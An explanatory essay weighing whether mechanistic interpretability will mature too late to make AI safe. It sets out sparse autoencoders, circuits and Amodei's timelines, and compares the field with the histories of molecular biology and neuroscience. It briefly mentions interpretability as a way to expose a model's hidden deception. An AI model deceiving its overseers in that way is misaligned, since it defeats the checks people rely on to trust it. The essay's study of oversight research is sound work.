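# Biology took a century: will understanding of neural networks come too late?

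## What is the argument that interpretability will arrive too late?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Engineers choose a network's overall layout and training procedure, but not the billions of internal numbers that determine what it does. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to improve the outputs. The engineers can therefore read every number in the finished network and still not know what most of them are for. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares them to a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but has no idea how it works.

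Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs. Many people in the field hope it will make AI safer, for instance by exposing deception that a model's behaviour alone would not reveal. They often compare their work to biology, which proved useful long before it was complete. But molecular biology and neuroscience took roughly a century to reach their current state, and some forecasts put very powerful AI only years away. If interpretability matures at biology's pace, it may do so after companies have deployed the systems it was supposed to check.

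### Features, superposition and circuits

A *feature* is a concept or property that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei mentions subtler features, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers there once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

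The obvious way to look for features is neuron by neuron, a neuron being one unit of the network whose activity is a single number. In language models this worked for some neurons, Amodei reports, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. A toy case with two neurons and three features shows how that is possible. Treat the activity of the two neurons as a point on a plane, and give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

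French = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, the network multiplies the current activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. French text then scores 1 for French and −0.5 for both cars and poetry, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative scores. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, provided the features rarely occur together. But the second neuron's activity goes up for cars and down for poetry, so it is hard to tell what the neuron represents by inspecting it alone.

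A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activity x as a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where n is usually much larger than the number of neurons. The training objective penalises any gap between the sum and the real activity, and it also penalises solutions in which many of the weights f differ from zero. Given the pair (−0.5, 0.87), a successful autoencoder for the toy case would return one active entry, the one for cars. The entries come without names, so a person or another AI model has to label each by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with this method. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

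A *circuit* is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard small example, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To find out whether the model had simply memorised the answer, the researchers built a stand-in for parts of it that was easier to interpret, and traced which features drove which others. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" promoted "Austin", though some shortcuts skipped the "Texas" step. A trace through a stand-in yields only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it on the real model too. When they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

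### Where the comparison with biology comes from

The biology analogy is the claim that trained networks are best studied the way biologists study organisms, by observing and experimenting on something that was grown, not designed. Its main source is Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. An early trace of it appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), a colleague's account of what Olah believed at the time. Olah wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists (who study how proteins interact) because their standards of evidence for tracing pathways seemed likely to apply to neural networks too. The next year, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find. *Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed,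 described the larger aim as turning interpretability into a natural science, like biology and chemistry.

Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, called interpretability a kind of alien biology and compared its researchers to early anatomists performing the first dissections. A gene can have several unrelated effects, and so can an artificial neuron. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, and separately trained networks often develop the same features. Olah described the piece as a rough note to be taken "with a big grain of salt", and noted that interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can access every weight in the network they study, while neuroscientists have no such access to a brain.

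"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", by Lindsey and colleagues, develops the analogy most fully. It compares training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate results. It also compares the tools that reveal features in a model to the microscopes that revealed cells, but warns against taking this too literally because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. The paper acknowledges that the science is at an early stage. Its tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

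The analogy with biology can also be used to answer sceptics. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, and that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could preserve the rare cases where risks tend to arise. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, drew on the analogy in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that biology lacks the elegant laws of physics but has still been "incredibly fruitful". On this view, interpretability can aim to be the biology of AI even if networks are too complex for anyone ever to understand fully.

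This answers the demand for completeness, but it is a weaker reply to the rest of the sceptical case, because Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to biology. They say biologists begin with an organism's higher-level characteristics, and they want AI researchers to do the same instead of starting from neurons and circuits. They object to the level of study and to the poor results from more than a decade of effort, but they make no claim about how long a science of networks must take.

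### Amodei's two clocks

Amodei writes in his essay that, on the trajectory of early 2025, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5–10 years. That would put this "MRI for AI", as he calls it, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" were possible as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, understanding would come three to nine years late.

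That subtraction is slightly unfair to him, because "as soon as" gives the earliest date in a forecast, while 5–10 years is a span he would bet on. He also denies that the race is all-or-nothing, since each advance makes some problems easier to find. He proposes more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The export controls are meant to give interpretability time to catch up, since democracies with a lead in AI could use part of it to wait. He thinks a lead of even one or two years could determine whether interpretability arrives in time. By his dates the gap is at least three years, so a lead of that size is enough only if powerful AI comes somewhat later than 2027 or interpretability somewhat earlier than 2030.

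The essay first describes an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but later describes a much less ambitious check-up with a high probability of catching a wide range of faults. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that real MRI scans show which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought neuron by neuron.

Amodei uses biological images (a plant, a bacterial colony, a doctor's scan) only to convey how opaque the models are and what a diagnosis might look like. He bases his estimate of 5–10 years on recent progress in interpretability, not on the history of biology.

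### The argument in four premises

The timescale argument takes the pace of biology as its guide instead. It can be put like this:

1. Trained networks resemble organisms in the respects that determine how quickly a science can come to understand its subject.
2. The sciences of organisms needed many decades to reach the level of understanding that AI safety would require of interpretability.
3. Interpretability makes a difference to safety only if it reaches that level before a certain point, the *deadline*.
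4. The deadline is years away and not decades.

From the first two premises it follows that interpretability will need many decades, and from all four that it will arrive too late.

This argument is a reconstruction, because there seems to be no canonical statement of it and the writers who come closest each hold only part of it. Olah and Lindsey and colleagues compare neural networks to biology, but they use the comparison to recommend a method and draw no conclusions from it about pace. Contributors to online forums have argued since 2022 that understanding very large networks in fine detail could take as long as understanding brains in fine detail. This is close to the full argument, but it relies more on complexity than on the historical record.

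Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, come close to this argument in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI" and observe that real biochemists know far more about their subject, despite having much worse access to it. They attribute this partly to biology's greater age and funding and partly to the difficulty of interpretability itself. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, and find it hard to see how the field could ever catch up at its current pace. They don't give a date, and a guess that spans a factor of 100 is too imprecise to support one.

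Soares had earlier made a related argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with biology. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argued that research that reveals how a model works will also reveal, probably sooner, how to make it more capable. Work on understanding would then bring the deadline closer, and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) would stay in "catch-up mode". If he is right, Amodei's two clocks are not independent, and putting more people on interpretability gains less time than it appears to.

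Nanda agrees that progress is slow but not that interpretability will arrive too late. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that in five or ten years people will understand models roughly as they now understand bacteria or the human body, and that complete understanding is very far off, if it ever comes. Nanda called this "a great summary" and added that the uses he has in mind, such as testing and monitoring models, do not require complete understanding. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach and that the field's practical successes so far have come from highly incomplete knowledge.

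The argument therefore depends on what "that level" means in the second and third premises. If it means complete understanding, a century is too short an estimate. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?*, most of the leading neuroscientists who were asked the title question suggested that we may never understand the brain completely. If "that level" means partial understanding, with enough knowledge of some mechanisms for some uses, biology reached it much earlier in many areas, and the second premise overstates how many decades it took. The argument works only if safety requires a level of understanding that biology also took very long to reach.

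People also disagree about the deadline. Amodei sets it at the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses", while the interpretability company Goodfire sets it at the wide deployment of superintelligent models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that the tools will be ready before then.

### The same years, the same work or the same discoveries

"As long as biology" can also mean at least three things, and they respond very differently to money, staff and better tools.

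The calendar version of the argument, that interpretability will take about as many years as biology did, seems the weakest of the three. It would be true if the duration of such a science depended little on how many people work on it or how fast their experiments run, perhaps because fields mature only as fast as generations of scientists replace one another. The prediction could also rest on statistics alone, since sciences of evolved, undesigned things have taken about a century. But there are very few such sciences, and their researchers spent much of that time on obstacles that networks don't present. Nanda points out that researchers can read all of a network's internal activity, rerun it under identical conditions and change one part at a time, none of which anyone can do with a living brain.

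The work version says that interpretability will take as much labour as biology, however many years that turns out to be. If W is the work required, N the number of researchers and r the work each does in a year, the time needed is

T = W / (N × r)

Suppose, for illustration, that biology took a million researcher-years. Nanda estimates that his field has a couple of hundred people. At biologists' productivity, 200 people would need 5,000 years, so with today's staff the work version is far more pessimistic than the calendar version. It also leaves far more room for improvement. Finishing in ten years would take a 500-fold increase in N × r, such as ten times as many people each working fifty times as fast, and the ease of experiments on networks has presumably supplied some of that already. The work version supports the conclusion only if W is comparable to biology's and N × r falls well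 short of the necessary increase before the deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that each generation of models tends to be much more complex than the one before, which would increase W while researchers are still working. The size of that increase depends on how many findings carry over from old models to new ones.

In the sequence version of the argument, interpretability needs a chain of discoveries like biology's, each dependent on the one before. The slow part is idea time, the time spent waiting for a new concept, which extra experiments do not directly shorten. Lindsey and colleagues call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and "still in search of the right abstractions", a description that might fit a field with much idea time ahead of it. Nanda recalls finding that a small network had learned to do a form of arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method he had not thought to look for.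 Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind team's essay, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they thought would work within ten years.

The sequence version holds only if the missing concepts are ones that nobody has yet, and if finding them must take decades even for a large and well-equipped field. The record so far is mixed. By Amodei's account, superposition blocked progress for a while, which is the sort of delay the sequence version predicts. Researchers got past it with the sparse autoencoder, an existing technique borrowed from signal processing. Olah was once sceptical of the likeness to neuroscience, but he changed his mind because his team kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. If that continues, interpretability can take many of its concepts from biology, and the more closely the two subjects resemble each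 other, the less time it should need.

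## How long did molecular biology and neuroscience take?

The second premise of the timescale argument is the historical claim that the sciences of organisms needed many decades. The usual round figure is a century, which is defensible, but so are several others, because neither molecular biology nor neuroscience has a clear starting date and both are unfinished.

### From nuclein to gene editing

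In 1869 Friedrich Miescher, working in Tübingen, collected white blood cells from the pus on surgical bandages and extracted an unfamiliar substance from their nuclei. According to *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*, it contained far more phosphorus than other substances from cells. He called it nuclein, and it is now known as DNA. Miescher later found that the heads of sperm consist almost entirely of nuclein bound to protein, and *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* reports that he suspected it had a role in heredity but mostly worked on other things. *Why Should a Genome Be Protected?* notes that his contemporaries attached little significance to the discovery.

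Chemists made progress over the next 75 years. By 1901 Albrecht Kossel had isolated the five bases, the small molecules that are the letters of DNA and its chemical relative RNA, and *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research* credits Phoebus Levene with showing how each base joins to a sugar and a phosphate. But the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan thought a gene was probably a particle of protein. *100 years of the theory of the gene* describes how biologists abandoned this view. In 1928 Frederick Griffith found that something in dangerous bacteria could make harmless ones dangerous, and in 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that this substance was DNA. Their extract still worked after enzymes destroyed any protein and RNA in it, but not after an enzyme destroyed the DNA.

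After Avery's result, chemists knew which molecule to study. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described its structure, two strands wound around each other, with the base A always opposite T and G always opposite C. Each strand is therefore a template for the other, which suggested how cells copy their genes. The bases can also appear in any order along a strand, so their order could carry information.

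Biologists next had to work out how to read the message. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei fed a bacterial extract an artificial RNA that repeated a single letter, and the extract produced a chain of just one kind of amino acid (amino acids are the building blocks of proteins). By 1966 several laboratories had worked out the meaning of all 64 three-letter words. Almost every organism uses the same code, so a bacterium ought to be able to make a human protein if given the gene. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues developed a way to do this, called recombinant DNA, by joining pieces of DNA from different sources and getting bacteria to copy the result. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

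Researchers published drafts of the human genome in 2001 and a version they called complete in 2003, though some stretches weren't sequenced until 2022. CRISPR, a gene-editing method, finds its target with a short piece of RNA whose letters pair with the DNA to be cut. It therefore relies on the pairing rule of 1953, and designing a treatment also requires the genome sequence, to check that the same letters don't occur elsewhere. Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy in November 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. For sickle-cell disease, the therapy edits a patient's genes to make up for the abnormal haemoglobin that Linus Pauling's group had identified as the cause in 1949, 74 years earlier.

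### From the neuron to the fly brain

The sequence of discoveries in neuroscience is less tidy. Around 1890 anatomists disagreed about whether the nervous system was a continuous net or a collection of separate cells. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used a silver stain that coloured a few cells completely and left their neighbours clear, and argued from what he saw that the cells were separate. Wilhelm Waldeyer named them neurons in 1891. The neuron doctrine, as this view became known, made it sensible to ask what one cell passes to the next and which cells connect to which.

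In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical impulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They worked on a squid fibre wide enough to hold an electrode, and summarised the result in an equation for the voltage V across the fibre's membrane:

C · dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

The left side is the rate at which the voltage changes, multiplied by the membrane's capacity to store charge. On the right, I is the current the experimenter injects, and the next three terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current (how easily it can flow), and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's gates are open. They also depend on the voltage, and this feedback produces the impulse. A small rise in voltage opens the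 sodium gates (m), so sodium flows in and the voltage rises sharply. Then the sodium gates shut (h) while the potassium gates open (n), which brings the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from measurements of the gates alone that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2.

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond strongly to a bar of light at one angle and weakly or not at all at others. Their finding is probably the closest thing in neuroscience to what interpretability researchers call a feature. Other laboratories could copy their method of recording from a cell and looking for whatever made it fire.

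The first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, or *connectome*, came in 1986 and mapped the 302 neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers photographed thin slices from five different worms under an electron microscope. They traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task. The map was still unfinished. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) mentions a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the underside of the body.

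A map of the adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) write in *Connectomes* that the fly's nervous system has 400 times as many neurons as the worm's and 7,000 times as many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Researchers have already used the map to make predictions that experiments confirmed. For example, they used the connections of a cell type named Dm3 to predict a circuit for seeing shapes and edges, and recordings in living flies later confirmed the prediction.

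### What the worm's wiring does and does not predict

Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years, making it the longest test of how much a complete map helps. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison of wiring with activity. The researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording from the others. By combining data from 113 animals, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the known wiring and standard assumptions about how the cells behave.

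The wiring was somewhat useful for prediction, since directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between them grew. But the simulation failed to predict how strongly each neuron would respond. It scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. Agreement stayed poor even when the team let the computer choose the best strength for every connection and whether it excites or inhibits, but not add new connections.

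Part of the trouble is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) gives a draft map of this second network and finds it dense. Randi and colleagues found that the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still badly, in mutant worms that largely lack this signalling. The wiring itself also varies. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

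*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall shape of the worm's wiring with that of its signaling network. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) reports that groups of neurons that are wired together mostly do not match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, a simple feeding organ. This suggested that the wiring might hardly matter. The same laboratory got a more encouraging result in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted a model to some of the recordings, using only connections that exist in the worm, and tested whether it could predict the rest. It did well, including on pairs of neurons with no direct connection, but did badly when Creamer scrambled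 the wiring or removed the restriction. So the wiring does constrain what the worm's brain does, but it took recordings of the living animal to find out how.

Behaviour is harder still. The volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a virtual worm since 2011, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can crawl but cannot yet learn or follow a temperature gradient. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and 96 muscles in a virtual body, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers tuned the strengths of its synapses until the activity looked right, rather than measuring them. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons mainly responsible for the worm's most common movements, but acknowledges that little is known about how the interneurons, the cells between sensory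 and motor neurons, make decisions together.

Some of the best predictions hardly use the wiring. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) infers a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Another team could predict which way a worm was about to turn by watching one type of neuron, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*. Models that forecast neural activity from past activity can predict about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, compared with the 284 used so far.

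None of this is enough to predict what a worm will do from its wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026), the latest wiring-based study, finds that in simulation the circuits for crawling forwards and backwards separate fairly cleanly into groups of neurons that respond together, while the sensory circuits are spread across several groups. It describes the relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

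A realistic virtual animal is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked in a very lifelike way, even though worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to produce the right output from whatever it was given, and they call the result "biologically meaningless". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) makes a similar complaint about the virtual flies that spread on social media after the release of a male fly's wiring diagram. Most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensing to movement.

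Interpretability need not fail in the same way. The worm's map lacks the strength of many connections, often doesn't show whether they excite or inhibit, and omits the neuropeptides. A trained network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and its neurons have no other way to signal one another. But even a perfect simulation of the worm would only bring neuroscientists to the point where interpretability researchers start, with a system they can run and alter at will but whose parts they cannot explain. Progress on explaining the worm's parts is not encouraging. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) counts 46 classes of interneuron and says the functions of 26 remain largely unknown.

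### Where the clock starts and stops

The dates above allow many answers to the question of how long biology took:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA isolated, 1869 | First CRISPR therapy, 2023 | 154 |
| DNA isolated, 1869 | Insulin from bacteria, 1982 | 113 |
| DNA isolated, 1869 | Genetic code, 1966 | 97 |
| DNA isolated, 1869 | DNA shown to carry heredity, 1944 | 75 |
| Double helix, 1953 | First CRISPR therapy, 2023 | 70 |
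| Double helix, 1953 | Insulin from bacteria, 1982 | 29 |
| DNA shown to carry heredity, 1944 | Genetic code, 1966 | 22 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | Insulin from bacteria, 1982 | 9 |
| Neurons named, 1891 | Adult fly wiring diagram, 2024 | 133 |
| Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952 | Adult fly wiring diagram, 2024 | 72 |
| Worm wiring diagram, 1986 | Worm's behaviour predicted from its wiring | 40 so far |

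The calendar version of the argument expects interpretability to take about as many years as biology did. The best match for it is probably 1869 to 1982, which is 113 years and close to the usual century. The premise concerns a level of understanding that people can rely on for something important, and insulin from bacteria, the 1982 endpoint, seems a fair example. Stopping in 2023 would imply that molecular biology wasn't good enough for anything until then.

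The weakest part of this estimate is the starting date. Nobody in 1869 thought they were founding molecular biology, and Miescher heads the list only because the substance he found turned out to matter. *The principle of uncertainty in biology*, an essay on whether machine learning will displace the study of mechanisms, dates the field's beginnings to the physicists who turned to living things after the Second World War. On that view, 1953 to 1982 is the fairer interval, which is 29 years instead of 113. If we count interpretability from *Zoom In* in 2020, which is also debatable, 113 years would end in 2133 and 29 years in 2049. Both are well after Amodei's dates, but the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster who expects very powerful AI around the middle of the century.

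No row in the table fits the work version, which counts labour instead of years. The 75 years before Avery's experiment are nearly half of the 154, but few people worked on nucleic acids for most of that time, so those years must account for a much smaller share of the work. If any interval is useful, it is a late one, such as 1953 to 2023, and we would still have to weight each year by the number of researchers active in it.

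The sequence version depends on how far along the chain interpretability already is. If interpretability has already identified its equivalent of DNA, the best match is the 22 years, from 1944 to 1966, that biologists needed to learn how to read DNA once they knew it carried heredity. If features turn out to be more like nuclein, which was real but whose importance was not yet understood, the best match is the 97 years from 1869 to 1966. Lindsey and colleagues remark that the field is still looking for the right abstractions, which points towards the longer figure. However, chemists also used the extra 75 years to develop the methods that Avery needed, so not all of that time was spent working out ideas.

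It took nine years to get from recombinant DNA to approved insulin. This is the most hopeful interval in the table and the only one within Amodei's 5–10 years. But when it began, biologists already knew the structure of DNA and the genetic code, and they had a working tool.

### Has neuroscience had its double helix?

The first gap between milestones in molecular biology is 75 years, and the next four are 9, 13, 7 and 9 years. The genome and the CRISPR therapy then took about 20 years each, perhaps because they were much bigger undertakings. In neuroscience the gaps are 61, 7, 27 and 38 years. A different choice of milestones would give different gaps, and molecular biology also gained a great many researchers after the war, which may have sped it up. Still, each step from 1944 onwards used the one before, which fits the usual story that finding out what genes are made of made everything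 after it easier.

The milestones of neuroscience depend much less on one another. The people who traced the worm's wiring did not need Hubel and Wiesel's results, and Hubel and Wiesel could have recorded from their cats without Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that the field is still waiting for its "microchip moment", whereas physicists learned how elementary parts interact and could then design new things from them. Discoveries such as Hubel and Wiesel's cells, they write, "did not make the next leap exponentially easier". They want to begin again with the worm and collect molecular, wiring and activity data from the same animals, and they expect it to take a long time to get from there to larger brains.

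Neuroscience arguably has two unifying discoveries already, the neuron and the nerve impulse, which both hold across an enormous range of animals. But neither lets us translate nerve activity the way the genetic code lets us translate a gene's sequence, from almost any species, into the protein it specifies. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain how a nerve fibre fires, but not what the firing means to the animal. They also don't describe the typical worm neuron very directly, because most of the worm's neurons seem to signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of impulses.

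Kyllmann and Keesey suggest that connectomes could do for neuroscience what genome sequences did for genetics. The comparison is reasonable as far as the data go, but biologists had already known the genetic code for 35 years when they got the human genome. Neuroscientists have complete connectomes of the worm and the fly but can interpret only parts of them, such as the Dm3 circuit. They may yet find a general rule for interpreting the rest, or no such rule may exist. "The principle of uncertainty in biology" argues that mechanistic explanation works when few components are involved and eventually breaks down as their number grows. Its example is protein folding, where the AI system AlphaFold predicts structures well from patterns in past data, without deriving them from first principles.

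Interpretability researchers also have the whole text before they have the code, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find part of that code. Boyden and Körding's complaint suggests judging sparse autoencoders by whether finding the features of one model has made the next model noticeably quicker to understand.

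## What made biology slow, and do the same causes apply to neural networks?

How relevant biology's history is to interpretability depends on why biology took so long. If the main obstacles were that living things are hard to see into and slow to experiment on, the history may have little bearing on computer programs. It may be highly relevant if biologists spent much of the time waiting for ideas. Five causes seem to account for most of the delay: poor instruments, slow experiments, too few researchers, the tangled systems that evolution produces, and concepts that had to be developed in a certain order.

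### Instruments, experiments and staff

Cajal argued around 1890 that neurons are separate cells, but nobody could see the gap between two of them until the 1950s, when biologists used electron microscopes. Poor instruments have hurt more recent projects too. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European effort, set out to simulate brains in fine detail. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, blames its modest results partly on bad management, but also points out that many of the tools for measuring those details did not exist and that the project never planned to measure them.

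Interpretability researchers mostly escape this problem, because they can read and change every value inside a network. But access doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Körding tried neuroscientists' standard methods on a microprocessor, a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that only one video game needed, which explains very little about how the chip runs games. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* compares these experiments to activation patching, in which researchers overwrite part of a network's activity and see what changes.

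Better instruments haven't been enough in neuroscience either. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that the past decade brought major advances in recording from brains, yet a theory linking neuron activity to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". Ba's group now uses a kind of sparse autoencoder on brain recordings, for example to separate the signals for how valuable and how noticeable something is, which dopamine neurons mix together. Ba asks whether the components the autoencoder finds are the real ones.

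Instruments can also find things that aren't there, and interpretability researchers are still working out when to believe theirs. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the few that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of error in interpretability. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against rival explanations.

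Slow experiments held biology back for longer. Gregor Mendel, who worked out the basic rules of heredity in the 1860s, could grow about one generation of peas a year. Geneticists later switched to fruit flies, which take about two weeks, and then to bacteria, which can take less than an hour. Neuroscientists studying learning or decisions can't switch to bacteria. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, describes a public database for which laboratories around the world had many mice do very boring tasks for a long time. The paper that most excited the neuroscientist had come out in February, more than three years after it was submitted.

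This cause barely applies to neural networks, because one person can run far more tests on them than any laboratory could run on mice. The main exception is research on how training produces a mechanism, which often requires retraining the network. For the largest models, that takes weeks or months.

Fast experiments also help less if understanding a network requires too many of them. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites mathematical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network of 20 neurons has about a million subsets that a researcher could switch off. One with 300, roughly the number in the worm, has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. But real networks may be much more orderly than the worst case. A good concept can also help researchers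 choose the few subsets worth trying.

A shortage of researchers slowed biology, and it also slows work on neural networks. Only a handful of people traced the worm's wiring, which is part of the reason it took 15 years. Neuroscience has since moved towards larger teams, and Mineault credits the Allen Institute in Seattle with delivering the brain atlases it promised in 2014 by putting hundreds of scientists on them. Interpretability is still a small field. Nanda estimates that it has a couple of hundred people, about a seventh of the 1,366 who attended the neuroscience conference Cosyne.

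Olah gave a keynote there by video and asked the audience to help. It doesn't seem to have gone well, since the same account reports that an openly hostile question drew applause. Its writer agreed with Olah that language models are easier to study than brains, but thought the neuroscientists who care most about intelligence in general had already left for AI, and that the rest want to understand animals. Even so, staff numbers are probably the easiest of the five causes to change, though how much faster a science moves when more people join it is a separate question.

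### What evolution left behind

After biologists worked out the genetic code, they expected to read an animal's gene straight through, as they could in bacteria. In 1977 they discovered that many animal genes come in pieces, separated by long stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Nothing in the code suggested this. Evolution keeps whatever works, however untidy, so biologists have had to find such complications one by one.

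Training also keeps whatever works, so we should expect some of the same mess in networks, though it should be easier to find. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises the brain's "astounding cellular diversity", whereas engineers build an artificial network from huge numbers of copies of a few simple parts.

The connections between those parts are harder to deal with. Systems biologists simplify gene networks by looking for small, recurring wiring patterns, and Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* reports that some of the same patterns appear in artificial networks. One kind of pattern made certain circuits in vision networks up to 50 times simpler. But the usual methods for finding patterns assume that most possible connections are absent, and in an artificial network most are present. Still, artificial networks may be less tangled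 than researchers have assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent Goodfire results which suggest that most individual neurons have a single main function.

### Idea time

A field can have plenty of data and still be stuck because it lacks a concept. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives an example from physics. Someone studying gases might find a quantity that rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two different gases mix. Without the concept of entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder), they would probably conclude that the quantity combined two unrelated things. Interpretability researchers conclude the same about many neurons, but perhaps some of those neurons also represent one thing that nobody has a word for.

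Biology was also slow because biologists lacked concepts they needed. Mendel published his results in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. Faster breeding experiments would not have helped much, because biologists first needed a physical structure that could carry Mendel's hereditary factors. By 1900 they had a candidate, having watched chromosomes divide and pass from cell to cell.

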